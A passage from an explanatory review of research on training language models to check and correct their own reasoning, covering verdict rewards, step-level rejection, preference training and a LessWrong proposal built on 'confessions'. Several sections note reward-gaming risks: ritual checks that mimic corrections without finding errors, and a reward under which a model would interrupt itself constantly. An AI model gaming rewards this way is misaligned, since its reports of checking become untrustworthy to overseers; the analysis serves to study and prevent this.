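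After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B also matched its number of attempts more closely to the difficulty of the problem. It made fewer attempts on the easiest problems in MATH-500 (2.2 instead of 3.3) and more on the hardest (5.3 instead of 4.1). For Qwen2.5-Math, the number of attempts hardly changed.

The verdicts were still poor after training. The published rates imply that Qwen2.5-Math rejected about 40% of its right answers before reinforcement learning, 35% after training with the final-answer reward, and 23% after training with the verdict reward. Most of these rejections only wasted computation, since the model usually reached the right answer again. But before training, the model was just 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and training raised this ratio only to 2.0 or 2.8, depending on the reward.

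Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after training on the examples, and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Checking can explain little of this gain, because the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 83.2%. The ability to find errors didn't carry over well to other subjects. On FOLIO, a test of logic, the model caught 32% of its wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 29% afterwards.

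### Training only on verdicts

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for judging their own answers correctly. Each model wrote eight answers to a problem and judged them, and the researchers used an answer key to score its judgements. The table compares this with ordinary training to solve the same problems. Accuracy and tokens are averages over six sets of mathematics problems, and the last column is accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

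| Model | Reward for | Accuracy | Tokens | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| | judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| | judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| | judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Surprisingly, learning to judge improved problem solving as much as learning to solve did. Alternating between the two rewards did better still, reaching 40.3% with the largest model. But the advantage in judging nearly disappeared at that size, and the study didn't test larger models.

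Chen and colleagues suggest that the solutions became shorter because the model learned to start a check only when it detected a likely error. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in the openings of solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The models trained to judge recovered more often than the others. This is evidence of a higher repair gain, but every opening contained a mistake, so the test can't show whether the models also stopped checking correct steps. The solutions may instead have become shorter because training never rewarded the long solutions that help with hard problems.

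The training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which affects the threshold. With one point per correct verdict, the model should reject an answer whenever the evidence is more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one. If only 5% of answers are wrong in actual use, the model will then reject any answer whose probability of error is above 5%. A developer could raise this threshold to 20% by giving right answers 4.75 times as much weight in training, so that the model rejects an answer only when the evidence is more than 4.75 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one.

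More seriously, the researchers discarded every problem on which all eight answers were wrong, because they considered these too hard to be useful. On the trap problems described earlier, where 95% of attempts give the same wrong answer, all eight attempts are wrong 66% of the time. The filter therefore removes two thirds of the traps, along with every problem the model always gets wrong. Ma and colleagues also left out very difficult problems during reinforcement learning. The discarded problems include those that produce the consistent, confident errors a confidence cut-off already misses. An answer key could still mark those answers as wrong, even if the model never finds the right one.

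### More checks, or better ones

A model can change how often it rejects its own steps without getting better at recognising errors. Yu, Xia and colleagues studied this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), using tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. The model judges each step, and a program deletes every rejected step so the model can try again.

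For a simplified version of this process with unlimited attempts, they prove that checking raises accuracy if the share of right steps rejected and the share of wrong steps accepted add up to less than 1, meaning that the verdicts are better than chance. The condition is this mild because rejecting a right step only uses up one of the unlimited attempts.

The table applies their formulas to a solution of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right when first written.

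| Verdicts | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Solutions correct | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 35% | 10 |
| strict | 30% | 50% | 47% | 14.7 |
| lenient | 10% | 80% | 39% | 11.2 |

Strict verdicts give higher accuracy if the model has enough steps to finish, but lenient verdicts can earn more reward when steps are tightly limited. Reinforcement learning made the multiplication models more lenient, so they rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that training mostly traded one kind of error for the other. If the verdict is treated as a trigger, training moved its threshold but did little to improve how well it separated right steps from wrong ones.

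When the models could skip checks, reinforcement learning made them check much more often if they sampled their training attempts at a temperature of 1.25, but not at 1. More frequent checks are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when to check.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for better checking in eight full-sized reasoning models. Over 90% of the stretches of reasoning between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. Long and colleagues found much the same for rechecks. The reasoning after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

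Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the first candidate answer by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 in a 32-billion-parameter one, but it raised the contribution of later reasoning by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Part of the gain in first answers could still come from better checks, because a model can correct a step before it has any answer, and this method would count that as a better first answer.

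Showing models more successful corrections didn't help either. Kang and colleagues trained two models on sets of solutions in which the share of examples that corrected a wrong answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the chance that a trained model's next candidate answer corrected a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%. The models apparently learned what a correction looks like without learning how to find the error.

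Rewarding the model's verdict on its draft separately from the final answer can discourage such ritual checks. *REIN* (2026) has the model judge its draft conclusion before it finalises an answer, and rewards the judgment only if it is correct. A model that routinely approves its drafts then loses this reward whenever a draft is wrong. Because the model judges only the draft's conclusion, the method can't teach it which step to go back to.

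### Preferring a correction to carrying on

Preference training shows a model two possible continuations and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses it in two stages. The model first learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. It is then given text that already ends in a wrong step, and learns to prefer a continuation that announces a mistake and corrects the step over one that builds on the mistake. The second stage used 8,416 pairs of continuations, and one version added GPT-4o's explanation of each mistake.

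Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. An earlier method equivalent to the first stage alone gained 0.9 and 0.3, so the pairs with corrections added only about 0.2 and 0.4 points. When the pairs included explanations, they added about 0.5 and 0.6.

The paper also compares this method with S2R on Llama-3.1-8B. The new method flagged fewer wrong steps than S2R (33% against 55%) but solved more of the MATH problems (51.0% against 48.7%). The paper's explanation, that a model must also avoid unnecessary corrections, is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include how often each model flagged correct steps. The accuracy gap is also doubtful. The paper gives S2R 84.4% on GSM8K, while Ma and colleagues reported 87.3% for their best version of the same model, about the same as the new method's 87.1%.

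Every pair in the second stage starts from a wrong step, so that stage doesn't discourage the model from announcing a mistake after a correct step. A developer could add pairs in which the last step is correct and the preferred continuation carries on from it. The share of these pairs would act like the penalty for a false alarm.

The paper's main example also shows how much a model can depend on mistakes being visible. A custodian has five days to clean 80 classrooms, takes 15 minutes for each and works eight hours a day. The task is to find the percentage of the day spent cleaning classrooms. The model divides the total of 20 hours by one eight-hour day and gets 250%. It rejects this as impossible, twice attributes the error to the multiplication by 100, and finally uses the 40 working hours in five days to get the correct answer of 50%.

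With 20 classrooms, the same mistake would give 62.5% instead of the correct 12.5%. Because 62.5% is a plausible answer, the model would not have had that reason to go back. Training data that contains only impossible results can't teach a model to check plausible ones.

### Recognising a failure sooner

*From Confession to Inhibition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training a model to recognise its failures at progressively earlier points. It is a proposal without results. The training has five stages:

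1. After finishing an answer, the model reports any failures in a separate message.
2. The model corrects failures before it ends its reply.
3. The model interrupts itself while a failure is under way.
4. The model hesitates at the point where the failure would have begun.
5. The model avoids the failure without any visible hesitation.

The first stage uses what OpenAI calls a confession, a second output rewarded only for honesty. The post argues that recognising a mistake after making it is easier than preventing it, and that the internal signals a model develops for recognising mistakes could help it prevent them. Models from the early stages would also label the training data for later stages. The maze results loosely fit the last stage, since the backtracking token almost disappeared as accuracy rose.

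The main measure is correction latency, the number of tokens between the start of a false claim and the model's first valid response to it, such as a correction or an expression of doubt. The proposed experiment uses a database of invented people, cities and books, so that a program can identify any claim the retrieved records don't support and mark where it begins. The experiment would compare an untrained model with models trained on the first stage, the first two stages and the first three stages. If the proposal is right, latency should fall with each added stage.

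A model could also reduce latency by learning where failures usually occur and interrupting itself there. To check for this, the post proposes training a probe on the model's internal state after completed failures, then applying it to unfinished answers. If interruptions come earlier but the probe can't predict failure any earlier, the model has probably learned where failures usually occur rather than how to recognize them. The proposal would also fail if the model became less accurate, or hedged or refused much more often, on questions that the records fully answer.

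As with Itkin's detectors, the average delay can look good if the model catches only the easy failures. The post describes a plan to show the whole distribution of delays, including failures caught only after the answer is complete, which would make this problem easier to see.

The proposed reward is less well specified. Every accurate interruption earns points, with more for earlier ones. If catching an error earns R points and a false alarm loses k, the model should interrupt itself when the probability of error exceeds k/(R + k). With k at 0.25, raising R from 1 to 1.5 lowers this threshold from 20% to 14%. A lower threshold makes sense if early checks repair more, as Jiang and colleagues' work on root errors suggests. But the post gives no explicit value for k, and if k were zero, the model would do best by interrupting itself constantly.

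The post acknowledges that interruptions could become a ritual, and suggests training the model to confess whether each one was justified. Someone would still have to judge those confessions, which is easy with a database and much harder with a proof. Failures are also unusually easy to spot with a database, because the model can find unsupported claims by checking them against the records. Success with the database would be little evidence that the training works on the average-speed problem, where the model has no records to check against.
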